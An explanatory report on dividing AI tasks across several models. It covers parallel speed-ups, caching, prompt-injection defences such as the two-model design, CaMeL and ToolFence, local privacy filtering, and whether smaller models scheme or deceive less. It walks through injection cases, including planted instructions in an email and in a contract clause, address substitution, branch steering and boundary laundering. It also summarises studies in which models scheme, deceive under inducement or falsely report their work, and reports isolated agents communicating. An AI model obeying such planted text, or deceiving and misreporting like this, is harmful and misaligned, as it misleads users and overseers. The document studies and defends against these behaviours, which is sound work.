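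Running independent subtasks in parallel doesn't always save time. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems on nine large tasks, such as building an online shop or writing a mathematics reference. Every system used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and speed was measured in words of finished product per second of waiting. Claude Code working without a team delivered 17.2 words per second, while Flow and MacNet, two systems with parallel workers, delivered 13.4 and 15.9.

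The researchers blame two kinds of extra work. Each worker has to rediscover things that the coordinator already established, which they call re-exploration. Someone also has to fix the inconsistencies between separately written parts, which they call alignment. A group of subtasks should therefore run in parallel only if:

sum of all subtask times > time of the slowest subtask + re-exploration + alignment

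To use this rule, the coordinator has to estimate the times before the work starts. Language models are bad at this because they tend to estimate how long a human engineer would need. For 59 subtasks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual times was only 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. For the number of output tokens, the correlation was 0.77. Lin and colleagues' system, SquidAgent, therefore applies the rule to tokens instead of seconds. To allow for errors in the estimates, it runs a group of subtasks in parallel only if the token estimate for running them in sequence is more than 1.9 times the estimate for running them in parallel.

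SquidAgent also reduces the two kinds of extra work. Each worker starts from a copy of the coordinator's session, so it already has the background. Before the workers start, the coordinator writes down shared conventions, such as names, formats and how the parts should connect.

SquidAgent delivered 38.1 words per second and finished the tasks 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code on average. A model judge scored it as meeting 98.2% of the requirements, compared with 97.1% for Claude Code. In tests that removed one feature at a time on four of the tasks, speed fell most, from 42.9 to 29.1 words per second, when the rule was removed and every eligible group ran in parallel.

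The mathematics reference helps explain why. Its six chapters suited parallel work, but its four appendices were full of cross-references. Writing the appendices in sequence produced 45 to 51 words per second, compared with 34 to 41 in parallel. Lin and colleagues set the threshold of 1.9 to separate the chapters from the appendices. The reference was also one of the nine test tasks, so its own result looks somewhat better than it should.

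Token counts are a good substitute for time only if all the models write at the same speed and tools add little delay. Suppose the coordinator in the contract example first writes 1,000 tokens explaining how the workers should interpret shared terms. The workers then write 400 tokens each, or 4,800 in total. By token count, parallel work still looks more than three times as fast (1,400 tokens on the longest chain instead of 4,800). But the frontier model needs 12.5 seconds to write the explanation, which raises the total from 28 seconds to 40 and removes almost all of the advantage over using the frontier model alone.

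Copying the coordinator's session is also less useful when the workers are smaller models. A provider can reuse processed text only for the model that processed it, so each small worker would have to process the copied context from the beginning.

### Starting before the request is complete

A system can also do some of the work before the user starts waiting. *Small Models, Big Results*, a Google study by Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025), gives an example in which a model infers what someone was trying to do on a website or phone, such as booking a particular flight. The model receives a screenshot and a description of the user's action at each step.

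Small models had difficulty with a whole session at once, so the researchers split the task. One small model summarises each step, and a second, specially trained small model infers the user's intention from all the summaries. On website sessions, splitting the task raised Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B's score from 0.66 to 0.75 out of 1, slightly above the 0.73 of the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Android sessions, the split system and the larger model scored about the same.

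The system can write most of the summaries while the user is still active. After the last action, only two calls remain, one to summarise the last step and one to infer the user's intention. The researchers also designed a variant that skips the last summary and gives the final screenshot directly to the second model. The table shows their estimates.

| Method | Output tokens | Cost per million sessions | Wait after the last action |
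|---|---|---|---|
| Specially trained small model, one call | 20 | $192 | 0.24 seconds |
| Small model with step-by-step reasoning, one call | 127 | $247 | 0.43 seconds |
| Split system | 622 | $600 | 0.60 seconds |
| Split system without the last summary | 514 | $407 | 0.24 seconds |

Cohen and colleagues report that splitting has two to three times the computational cost of the small-model baselines. The $600 in their table seems too high, because their price formula gives $459 for those token counts. They calculated the waiting times from published speeds rather than measuring them, using 0.2 seconds of delay per call and 550 output tokens per second.

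Leaving out the last summary saves 0.36 seconds, more than half of which is the fixed delay of making another call. The researchers report that this did not lower quality. Starting the summaries before the session ends saves more time. If the system waited until the end and then wrote them one after another, the same formula would give a wait of about 2.5 seconds.

Cohen and colleagues report that a large model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, took about 100 times as long to begin its answer as a small one, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and about 5 times as long to write each token. At that ratio, if the small model needed 0.2 seconds to begin, the large one would need about 20 seconds. Part of the difference probably comes from the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro writes before it answers, so the gap would probably be smaller for a large model that answers immediately.

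The contract system could also have a program divide the contract by its headings and start the workers while the coordinator is still writing its plan. If the plan matches this division, the wait falls from 28 seconds to 24. If it doesn't, the company loses less than a cent on the discarded calls and has to run the workers again. Starting early is safe for steps that only read and analyse, but it is a bad idea for a step that sends an email or changes a database, because the system may be unable to undo it.

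### Caching, loading and leaving steps out

Prompt caching saves reading time as well as money, but it doesn't make a model write faster. In the contract example, caching could save up to 6 seconds when the frontier model works alone, but only about 1 second in the split version, which spends little time reading. Caching matters much more for long agent sessions. The hypothetical 100-step agent described earlier re-reads 4.95 million tokens, which would take over 8 minutes at 10,000 tokens per second. Dividing its work into four separate parts would reduce this to 2 minutes, even if the parts ran in sequence. Caching could remove most of the wait in either case.

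Caching covers only the unchanged beginning of a prompt, so TechRadar's *Scaling smart* recommends putting fixed text first and text that changes last. In a split system, the shared instructions and definitions should therefore come before the section each worker has to check.

A company that runs its own models may also have to wait for them to load. A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, so loading it from a disk that reads 2 gigabytes per second takes 8 seconds, longer than any worker in the contract example needs for its subtask. Keeping the model in memory avoids the delay but ties up expensive hardware even when nobody is using it. A system with several specialised models needs enough memory for all of them or has to keep swapping them. Using one small model for every worker is therefore often faster, even if a specialised model would do some subtasks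 better.

Some subtasks need only a single model call and no tools. APWA runs these without setting up a separate computing environment, which lets it process 10 to 100 times as many subtasks in the same time, according to Rose and colleagues. The coordinator has to recognise which subtasks are simple enough, because a worker run this way can't use tools if it turns out to need them.

Merging two steps removes a handoff and the fixed delay of a call. In Santos's tax pilot, each worker beyond the first added about 1.6 seconds to the median time. Merging everything would have been fastest but might have been less accurate than keeping two workers. The best steps to merge are those that only reformat or pass on a result. Checks are better kept separate, because a model that writes and checks an answer in the same call is likely to repeat its own mistake.

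LAMaS skips steps while the task is running. During training, it penalises slow steps in proportion to their effect on the wait, so a step on the critical path receives the full penalty. When it answers a question, a small neural network estimates after each step whether the remaining ones are worth the time, based on how many steps are finished, how many of the answers so far agree, and how difficult the question seems. On GSM8K, LAMaS took about a third as long as the fastest earlier multi-agent system and was at least as accurate.

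The system took almost 5 seconds longer per question than a single call and was 4.7 percentage points more accurate. But stopping when answers agree is risky, because Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same mistake. When they do, the system may skip the step that would have caught it.

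## Limiting what each model can see and do

Dividing a task into separate calls lets an operator set different permissions for each. For example, one model can read a document but has no tools, while another can send emails but never sees the document. This separation is the basis of the strongest structural argument that splitting improves safety, and it mainly addresses prompt injection.

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the latest message, a picnic invitation that ends with an instruction for any AI assistant reading it to reply with a pancake recipe. The assistant may well send one, because the model receives the user's request and the message as a single sequence of tokens. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that no known method reliably makes a model follow instructions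 in one part of its text and ignore those in another. A recipe is harmless, but the sender could just as easily have told the assistant to delete the inbox or forward it to a stranger.

Under the security principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access its job requires. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies this by requiring that, once a model has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. In a split system, a model that reads untrusted text should therefore have no power to act. A filter that catches 99% of injected instructions isn't a good enough substitute, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. Asking the user to approve every action doesn't work well either, because people soon click "OK" without reading.

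### The two-model design

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a system with three parts. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may control everything it writes. The controller is ordinary software that runs the tools and carries information between the two models. It would handle the picnic invitation like this:

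1. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under the name $VAR1. It tells the privileged model the name but not the content.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the user sees the summary.

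The quarantined model may still follow the line about pancakes, but it can only write a recipe in place of the summary. The privileged model, which can send email, never receives that line.

Willison makes an exception for answers from the quarantined model that the controller can verify belong to a fixed set, such as "urgent" or "not urgent". The controller may pass these on, but it must never pass on free text, because an injection can make one model repeat a hostile instruction to the next. An ordinary chain of calls therefore lacks this protection.

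The controller also has to restrict what it displays. A link can carry private data in its address, and an image can send that data out as soon as it loads. Even with these restrictions, an attacker could use a summary to persuade the user to copy private text into a hostile website. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection.

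### CaMeL: checking where each value came from

The two-model design also has a flaw that Willison had not noticed. An attacker can change a value used in the privileged model's plan without changing the plan itself. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different address, and the controller will then send the document to the attacker.

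*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind by Debenedetti and colleagues, describes this gap and a system that addresses it, called CaMeL. A planning model sees only the user's request and turns it into a program in a restricted form of Python. A simplified version for Bob's document would be:

```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
address  = extract("Bob's email address", notes)
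title    = extract("the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

A second model, which has no tools, carries out the two `extract` steps. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line, calls the tools, and records which values each new value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL tags each value with its sources and with who may read it.

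Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the call's inputs and their tags. For example, a policy could allow `send_email` only if the recipient may read the attachment. If the attacker has replaced Bob's address, the new address isn't on the document's list of readers, so the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user to approve it.

The extraction model can be smaller than the planning model because finding an address is easier than writing a program. This saves money, but the protection would be the same if both roles used the same model.

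### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with injections planted in the data. Three papers that propose rival defences also include their own tests of CaMeL on AgentDojo. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Measured by | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks successful, undefended | Attacks successful, CaMeL |
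|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) | GPT-4o-mini | 73% | 48% | 17% | 0% |
| *AttriGuard* (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 38% | 17% | 0% |
| *ToolFence* (2026) | Qwen3-max | 66% | 43% | 21% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack in these tests but reduced the number of completed tasks by about a third. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* reports that it took 49 seconds per task instead of 5.3, and *ToolFence* reports 82 seconds instead of 6.3. *ToolFence* attributes the delay to repeated model calls to write and run the program.

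Estimates of CaMeL's token use vary widely. According to *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL's developers reported about 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens of an ordinary agent, while *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* measured 7.2 times the tokens in total. The higher figures may be overstated because researchers have little reason to tune a competitor's system carefully.

CaMeL reduces task completion less when the models are stronger. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinator assigns industrial maintenance tasks to four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. This more favourable result comes from a team that includes one of CaMeL's developers.

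Most of the remaining failures occur because the planner has to fix its plan before seeing any data. It also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers added the formats to the tool descriptions. This approach is particularly unsuited to a request to read the inbox and follow the instructions in the messages, because the actions come from untrusted text. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* reports that CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks in the AgentDyn benchmark.

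### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a tool call that the program doesn't contain, but not that the result is correct. If a program emails today's calendar to the user's boss, an injection in a calendar entry can still change what the email says.

An attacker can also influence which of the planned steps the system takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner for these agents has to prepare for many possible screens in advance, so a typical program has about 40 branches, compared with 4 for AgentDojo. One branch might dismiss a cookie notice if one appears. In the demonstration, the agent clicked a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement and was taken to an attacker's website, even though every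 action was part of the approved program.

Policies help little here, because the same click command can close a notice or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm each target, but they also devised attacks against both checks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, their design kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

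The tags can also miss some influences. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an untrusted document contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the variable stays "no" and keeps its trusted tag, even though its value now depends on the document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies this gap in CaMeL's tracking. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal comparison, concludes that tracking data flow without control flow is insufficient for some programs. CaMeL has a strict mode intended to close this gap, but the comparison does not model it.

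The guarantee also depends on trusting the right inputs. CaMeL trusts the descriptions of its tools, so a malicious description can reach the planner directly. *ToolFence* reports that 12% of attacks on MCPTox, a benchmark of such attacks, succeeded against CaMeL with Qwen3-max. On AgentLAB, where an attacker spreads an injection over many records in a long task, 35% succeeded. The user's own request is another weak point, because people paste in text they haven't checked. Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and if the policies ask for approval too often, users will again click "OK" without reading.

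### Six ways to restrict an agent

CaMeL is one of several designs that give up some flexibility in return for protection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare six patterns.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | A model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little through the results, but the agent cannot react to them either |
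| Plan then execute | A model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Make the model misjudge that document |
| Two models | Willison's design | Falsify an extracted value |
| Code then execute | A model writes a program for the task, as in CaMeL | Falsify a value, unless a policy blocks its use |
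| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Affect the steps before the removal |

The last pattern protects against hostile users. In the paper's example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query. The software then deletes the request, so the model sees only the database results when it writes the quote.

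The right pattern depends on the task. A customer service bot that only sends people to the right settings page can use an action selector, which is simple and very restrictive. An assistant that searches files for invoices and emails them to the accounts department needs more freedom, so it can use map-reduce, in which a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Malicious text in a file can then cause that file to be included but can't change the recipient.

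The contract example resembles map-reduce, because each worker reads one part of the contract and needs no tools. If the other party has hidden an instruction in clause 30 for AI reviewers to report no conflicts, a single model that reads the whole contract may follow it throughout the memo. In the split version, only the worker with clause 30 sees the instruction, unless that worker copies it into the findings it passes to the model that writes the memo.

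To prevent this, the system could let workers return only a clause number, a policy rule number, and a verdict from a fixed list. A program would then insert the quoted clauses into the finished memo. However, the memo model could no longer use the clauses' wording to reconcile contradictory findings, and a worker could still return a false "no conflict" for the text it has read.

### How a team of secure agents can be insecure

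Applying CaMeL to every agent in a team does not make the team secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, all of which used CaMeL without additional policies. The user asked the team to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to also email the details to an outside address.

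The database agent and the coordinator both handled the text as untrusted data, so their programs did not change. But the coordinator then put the summary into its brief to the notification agent, which treated the brief as a request from its user. Its planner therefore read the hidden instruction and added an email to its program. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, the guarantee fails for at least one request in any such team with a tool that returns untrusted data.

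The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives every handoff two channels. One carries the written instruction, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of it. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planner can refer to by name but never read. The notification agent's instruction would then be to send the supplied text to the supplied recipient.

The researchers tested this by dividing AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialised agents under a coordinator. The table shows the share of 949 attacks that succeeded against each model.

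| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than 1 point for the two strongest models.

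No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so on this benchmark CaMeL made the model less useful without measurably improving security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, and in a large public competition where attackers could adapt their methods, they succeeded against every frontier model tested.

### Permissions matter more than the number of models

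The system in the first column of that table also divided its tools among specialised agents, yet more than a third of the attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded. Multi-CaMeL differed in using software to prevent untrusted text from entering an instruction. It used the same model in every role, so stopping the attacks didn't require different models.

Permissions can also protect a single agent that reads untrusted text and uses tools. *ToolFence* derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. A program then checks every tool call, including the source of sensitive inputs such as a recipient or an account number. A separate model reviews only calls that the list doesn't cover. With Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed 64.3% of tasks, compared with 66.3% without the defence.

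Checking the inputs is essential. Removing those checks in a test with Llama 3.3 70B raised the share of successful attacks from 5% to 24%, because an attacker could misuse a permitted tool by changing the recipient. Even with the checks, 29% of attacks succeeded on AgentLAB's long tasks with Qwen3-max. In one failure outside AgentLAB, the user's own request gave an attacker's account number as that of their "new landlord", and the check accepted the number because it came from the user.

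The table shows how much time and how many tokens several defences from 2026 used on AgentDojo, compared with an undefended agent. *TraceGrant* (2026) checks each action against a record of what the user authorised. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) protects against malicious tool descriptions by planning in isolation. In *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, a planner specifies which tool each sensitive value must come from, so that a flight number planted in a hotel listing can't end up in a booking.

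| Defence | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *TraceGrant* | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| *ToolFence* | 1.6 times | close to the undefended agent |
| *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* | 1.9 times | 4.2 times |
| *Think Twice Before You Act* | 3.7 times | 1.5 times |
| CaMeL, measured by two rivals | 9 to 13 times | 7.2 times (one rival) |

These results come from benchmark runs with different models, not from live products, so small differences between them mean little. They suggest that rule-based checks around one agent can take much less time than CaMeL's strict separation, but the operator loses the guarantee that the model choosing the actions never reads hostile text.

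These designs work only if the system enforces the restrictions. A prompt injection may override an instruction not to send email, but a worker without access to the mail server can't send email whatever its prompt contains. Shared folders, logs and stored memory can connect workers that appear separate on a diagram. In August 2026 the research organisation METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with each other.

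Allowing or blocking whole programs or networks may be too coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a worker needs email for its job, a prompt injection can use that permission to send confidential data in an ordinary-looking message. The software therefore has to check what each message contains and who will receive it.

### Keeping private details from an outside model

Permissions can also protect information from the model itself. A company may trust a small model on its own machine with personal data but not want to send the data to the provider of a stronger one. Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, tested a system in which the local model asks the outside model for help without revealing who the user is. It has three steps:

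1. The local model reads the user's query and writes a new prompt that leaves out private details.
2. The outside model answers the new prompt.
3. The local model combines that answer with the original query to write the final response.

In one example, a user wants a formal email applying for a job at a named company in a named city. The outside model receives only a request for an application email to the human resources department of "a company", and the local model can restore the company's name.

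The researchers tested the system on 237 real queries from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The local model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the outside model was GPT-4o-mini. A judge model assessed whether each response was at least as good as the original ChatGPT answer. It also counted how many of the private details, such as names and employers, appeared in the prompt sent to the outside model.

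| Arrangement | Responses at least as good | Private details revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside model, full query | 88.2% | 100% |
| Outside model, details blacked out | 77.2% | 0% |
| Local model alone | 81.5% | none, because nothing leaves the machine |
| PAPILLON | 85.5% | 7.5% |

Blacking out the details produced worse responses than the local model gave by itself. PAPILLON did better than both, but its lead over the local model was only 4 percentage points, or about nine queries in this test. To get that gain, the user has to let some private details leave the machine. The outside model also cost about a fifth more, rising from $0.063 to $0.076 for all the queries, because its answers were longer. These figures exclude the cost of running the local model. The three steps also have to run in sequence, which adds latency.

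The result depends heavily on the local model. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the system revealed 39% of the private details, and only 58% of responses were good enough. Mistral-Small, with 22 billion parameters, matched the best response quality but still revealed 27% of the private details. It tended to remove people's names but leave nationalities and company names. Sometimes the local model also changed the task. In one case, the user wanted an email rewritten, but the outside model received a question about cheap transport.

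Li and colleagues counted only details stated openly in the query. A medical condition or an unusual combination of facts can identify someone even if the query doesn't name them, and is harder to find and remove. The models date from 2024, so a current local model might reveal less, or answer well enough to make the outside model unnecessary.

PAPILLON relies entirely on the local model to keep private details out of the prompt. Willison notes that CaMeL can protect privacy more strictly if the planning model runs at an outside provider and the extraction model runs on the user's own machine. The provider then receives the user's request but none of the emails or files, because the interpreter never sends them. This setup doesn't protect private details in the request itself, which is the problem PAPILLON was designed to address.

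The contract system described so far is not private, even if all twelve workers run on the company's own machines. The frontier model receives the table of contents to write the plan and the workers' findings to write the memo. A program could replace the parties' names with placeholders before each of these calls and restore them in the finished memo, but the amounts and dates might still identify the deal.

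## Whether smaller models deserve more trust

Replacing the parties' names with placeholders protects a contract regardless of the size of the model that reads it, and most permissions and information barriers also work at any model size. Some advocates of splitting also claim that small or weak models are themselves safer to rely on. If that is true, an operator should give them as much of the work as they can handle.

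### The argument from weakness

The Delegation Risk Framework's *FAQ & Common Objections*, part of a website on budgeting for the harm AI systems might do, argues that older and weaker models make more capability errors but fewer alignment failures. A capability error is a wrong answer from a model that isn't good enough at the job. An alignment failure is competent work towards the wrong goal, which includes deceiving the user. The site considers the trade worth making if checks catch the capability errors, because alignment failures are hard to detect and potentially catastrophic. It also argues that narrow components are easier to verify than general agents. It concedes that there is no proof of any of this for AI systems specifically, only analogies with fields such as aerospace, a logical argument, and the results of deliberate attempts to break such systems.

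The trade fails if checks miss ordinary mistakes. In two of the studies described earlier, model judges caught only a fifth to a quarter of faults. With checks that poor, using a weaker worker model mainly adds errors that nobody notices. The trade also assumes that a weak model can do less harm, that it deceives less, and that people can test it more fully.

Smaller models are less able to cause harm that takes skill. *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* (2025) describes Apollo Research's review of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Apollo judged that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, even when it was working against its developers. Apollo still advised against deploying that version because it deceived so often in the tests.

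A model doesn't need to be capable to do harm through the access it has. A small model with authority to issue refunds can pay out thousands of wrong ones. For a refund bot like this, Delegation Risk Framework's *Implementation Decision Guide* recommends two different narrow models that must agree, plus human approval for large refunds. Those safeguards would protect the company just as well if both models were large.

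### Whether weaker models deceive less

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists three abilities that strategic deception requires: recognising the situation (such as whether the model is being tested or in real use), choosing actions for their consequences, and representing what other people believe. Early models lacked these abilities. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a version of GPT-3 failed to carry out deception strategies even in simple scenarios that GPT-4 could handle.

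A strong model may be able to deceive but rarely do it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the ability to deceive can grow with scale, while the goal it serves comes from the prompt. A weak model may be honest only because it can't deceive, and that kind of honesty ends when a more capable successor replaces it.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) gives the clearest example of models lacking the ability to deceive. It tested models in a game where some players have to hide their role. Leading models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lied in every trial, while the smallest models were often too confused about their role to play. But Grok 3, a large model, lied in only 2 of 10 trials, so capability alone did not determine whether a model lied, and the samples were small. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025) tested ability and inclination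 separately by running two games with and without an instruction to scheme. With the instruction, most of the four models tested scored near the maximum on basic tactics such as withholding information. Without it, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 used more of the advanced tactics than GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

Apollo's own tests placed models in situations where covertly working against their developers, or scheming, would serve a goal. One version of the prompt included an instruction to pursue the goal above everything else, while another only stated the goal. More capable models schemed more on average, but results varied widely by task, and some of these models schemed significantly less on particular tasks. Apollo warns that the tests mix ability with inclination, so a model that schemes 70% of the time isn't necessarily better at it than one that schemes 30% of the time. Comparing two versions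 of Claude Opus 4 is more informative. When the prompt only stated the goal, the released version schemed about half as often as the earlier one, which suggests that training can change the inclination without making the model smaller. Even so, the released Opus 4 schemed more than any of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models.

The best statistical support for the argument from weakness comes from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures whether models state falsehoods under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more factually accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (a rank correlation of −0.60).

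Results differ on a newer benchmark, *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which has 1,532 tasks in two versions each. The neutral version contains routine instructions, and the other adds an inducement to deceive, such as a threat, a reward, a conflict of duties or a gap in supervision. Both versions give the model the facts, so a false report is less likely to be an honest mistake. The table shows how often the lighter and stronger models from each of three companies deceived when there was an inducement.

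| Model | Using tools and reporting | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (lighter) | 78.4% | 43.5% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 80.6% | 21.9% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (lighter) | 45.5% | 27.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.8% | 31.7% | 47.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (lighter) | 66.6% | 28.0% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.0% | 64.4% | 83.3% |

The lighter model deceived more often in five of the nine comparisons, and testing under ordinary conditions would not always have revealed this. Haiku 4.5 deceived slightly less often than Opus 5 on neutral tool tasks (7.1% against 9.3%), but nearly twice as often with an inducement. Haiku 4.5 was also much more susceptible than the other Claude models when supervision had gaps. In one such task, the agent is told that the system checks only whether attachments are complete and otherwise accepts what the agent reports. A worker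 whose report gets only a format check is in much the same position.

These studies disagree partly because they count different things. Claiming to have downloaded a file that doesn't exist takes no long-range planning, so a weak model can do it as easily as a strong one, whereas Apollo's scenarios reward planning. There is therefore some evidence that small models are less prone to elaborate schemes, but little that their reports are more honest. Xu and colleagues used a Claude model as the main judge, although it agreed with human annotators on 97 of 100 sampled cases.

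None of these comparisons isolates size, because the models also differ in training and age. Each test also gave the model a whole task or a role in a game, so it is still unknown how often a model deceives when it sees one twelfth of a contract, has no tools and gains nothing by lying.

### Resistance to hostile text

A small model might be easier to mislead with instructions hidden in a document because it is worse at telling them apart from the task it was given. It might also be harder to mislead because it can't carry out what the attacker wants. Both effects seem to occur. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks succeeded far less often against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite than against the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

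To rule out simple incompetence, *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) compared Qwen-2.5 models that got at least 90% of clean prompts right. Changing the model family made more difference to how often injections succeeded than doubling the size did. Injections succeeded 47.0% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 42.5% against a compressed 14-billion-parameter one, but only 27.1% against Llama-3.1-8B, which did the normal task equally well.

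Other model families show no steady pattern either. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that sort search results. Larger Gemma-3 models were mostly easier to fool, while the Qwen-3 results went up and down as the models got larger. One attack fooled the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model 99.9% of the time. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of size because its three scoring models had the same training data. Inserted sentences misled the larger models more often, but the middle model, with 3 billion parameters, was generally the hardest to fool.

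Workers also need to stick to the evidence when the person asking wants a different answer. In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026), the 1- and 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 models got nothing right when the prompt appealed to an authority. Some larger models did better, but again performance did not improve steadily with size.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation between frontier models' capability and their resistance to attack. In their competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An operator who needs a worker model to read untrusted text would therefore do better to choose it by its test results than to assume that a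 larger or smaller one is safer.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports that small open reasoning models generally resisted prompt injections better when they had more tokens to reason with. The extra output uses up some of the time and money saved by using a small model.

Most of these studies tested general models. There is very little evidence on how well small models fine-tuned for one job resist attackers who have had time to study them. This case matters most to advocates of narrow workers.

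### What testing a narrow model establishes

Suppose a company wants to show that a contract worker is right 99.6% of the time, the standard worked out earlier. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent tests is:

P(no errors) = (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* = 0.004, this falls below 5% at about 750 tests. The company therefore needs 750 sections without an error before it can be 95% confident that the worker is good enough. At the prices used earlier, running the tests costs about 55 cents with the small model and $12 with GPT-6.1-Sol. Having a lawyer mark the 750 sections costs far more than either, and that cost is the same for both models. So nearly all of the improvement in testability comes from giving the worker a narrow job, and a frontier model doing the same job is almost as easy to test.

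The result also holds only for contracts like those in the test. A worker that has passed on English office leases may make mistakes on a software licence, and testing it on 750 more leases would not reveal the problem. Nobody could test a meaningful fraction of all possible 5,000-token sections. Exhaustive testing is realistic only for inputs such as a form with a few fixed options, which ordinary code can usually handle. The *Implementation Decision Guide* recommends code wherever someone can specify the behaviour formally. It recommends a fine-tuned model only where nobody can specify the behaviour formally, the domain is narrow and training data exist.

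Fine-tuning makes the desired behaviour more likely on inputs that resemble the training examples, but it doesn't guarantee that behaviour on any input. An operator can guarantee the format of the output with constrained decoding, which Sharma and Mehta (2025) describe in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*. At each step, software rules out every token that would break the required structure. This works for a model of any size, as long as the operator controls its output token by token. But if the worker has to choose between "conflict" and "no conflict", it will return one of them for the software licence too, and that answer will look as valid as any other. Adding a "cannot tell" option helps if the model uses it when it should.

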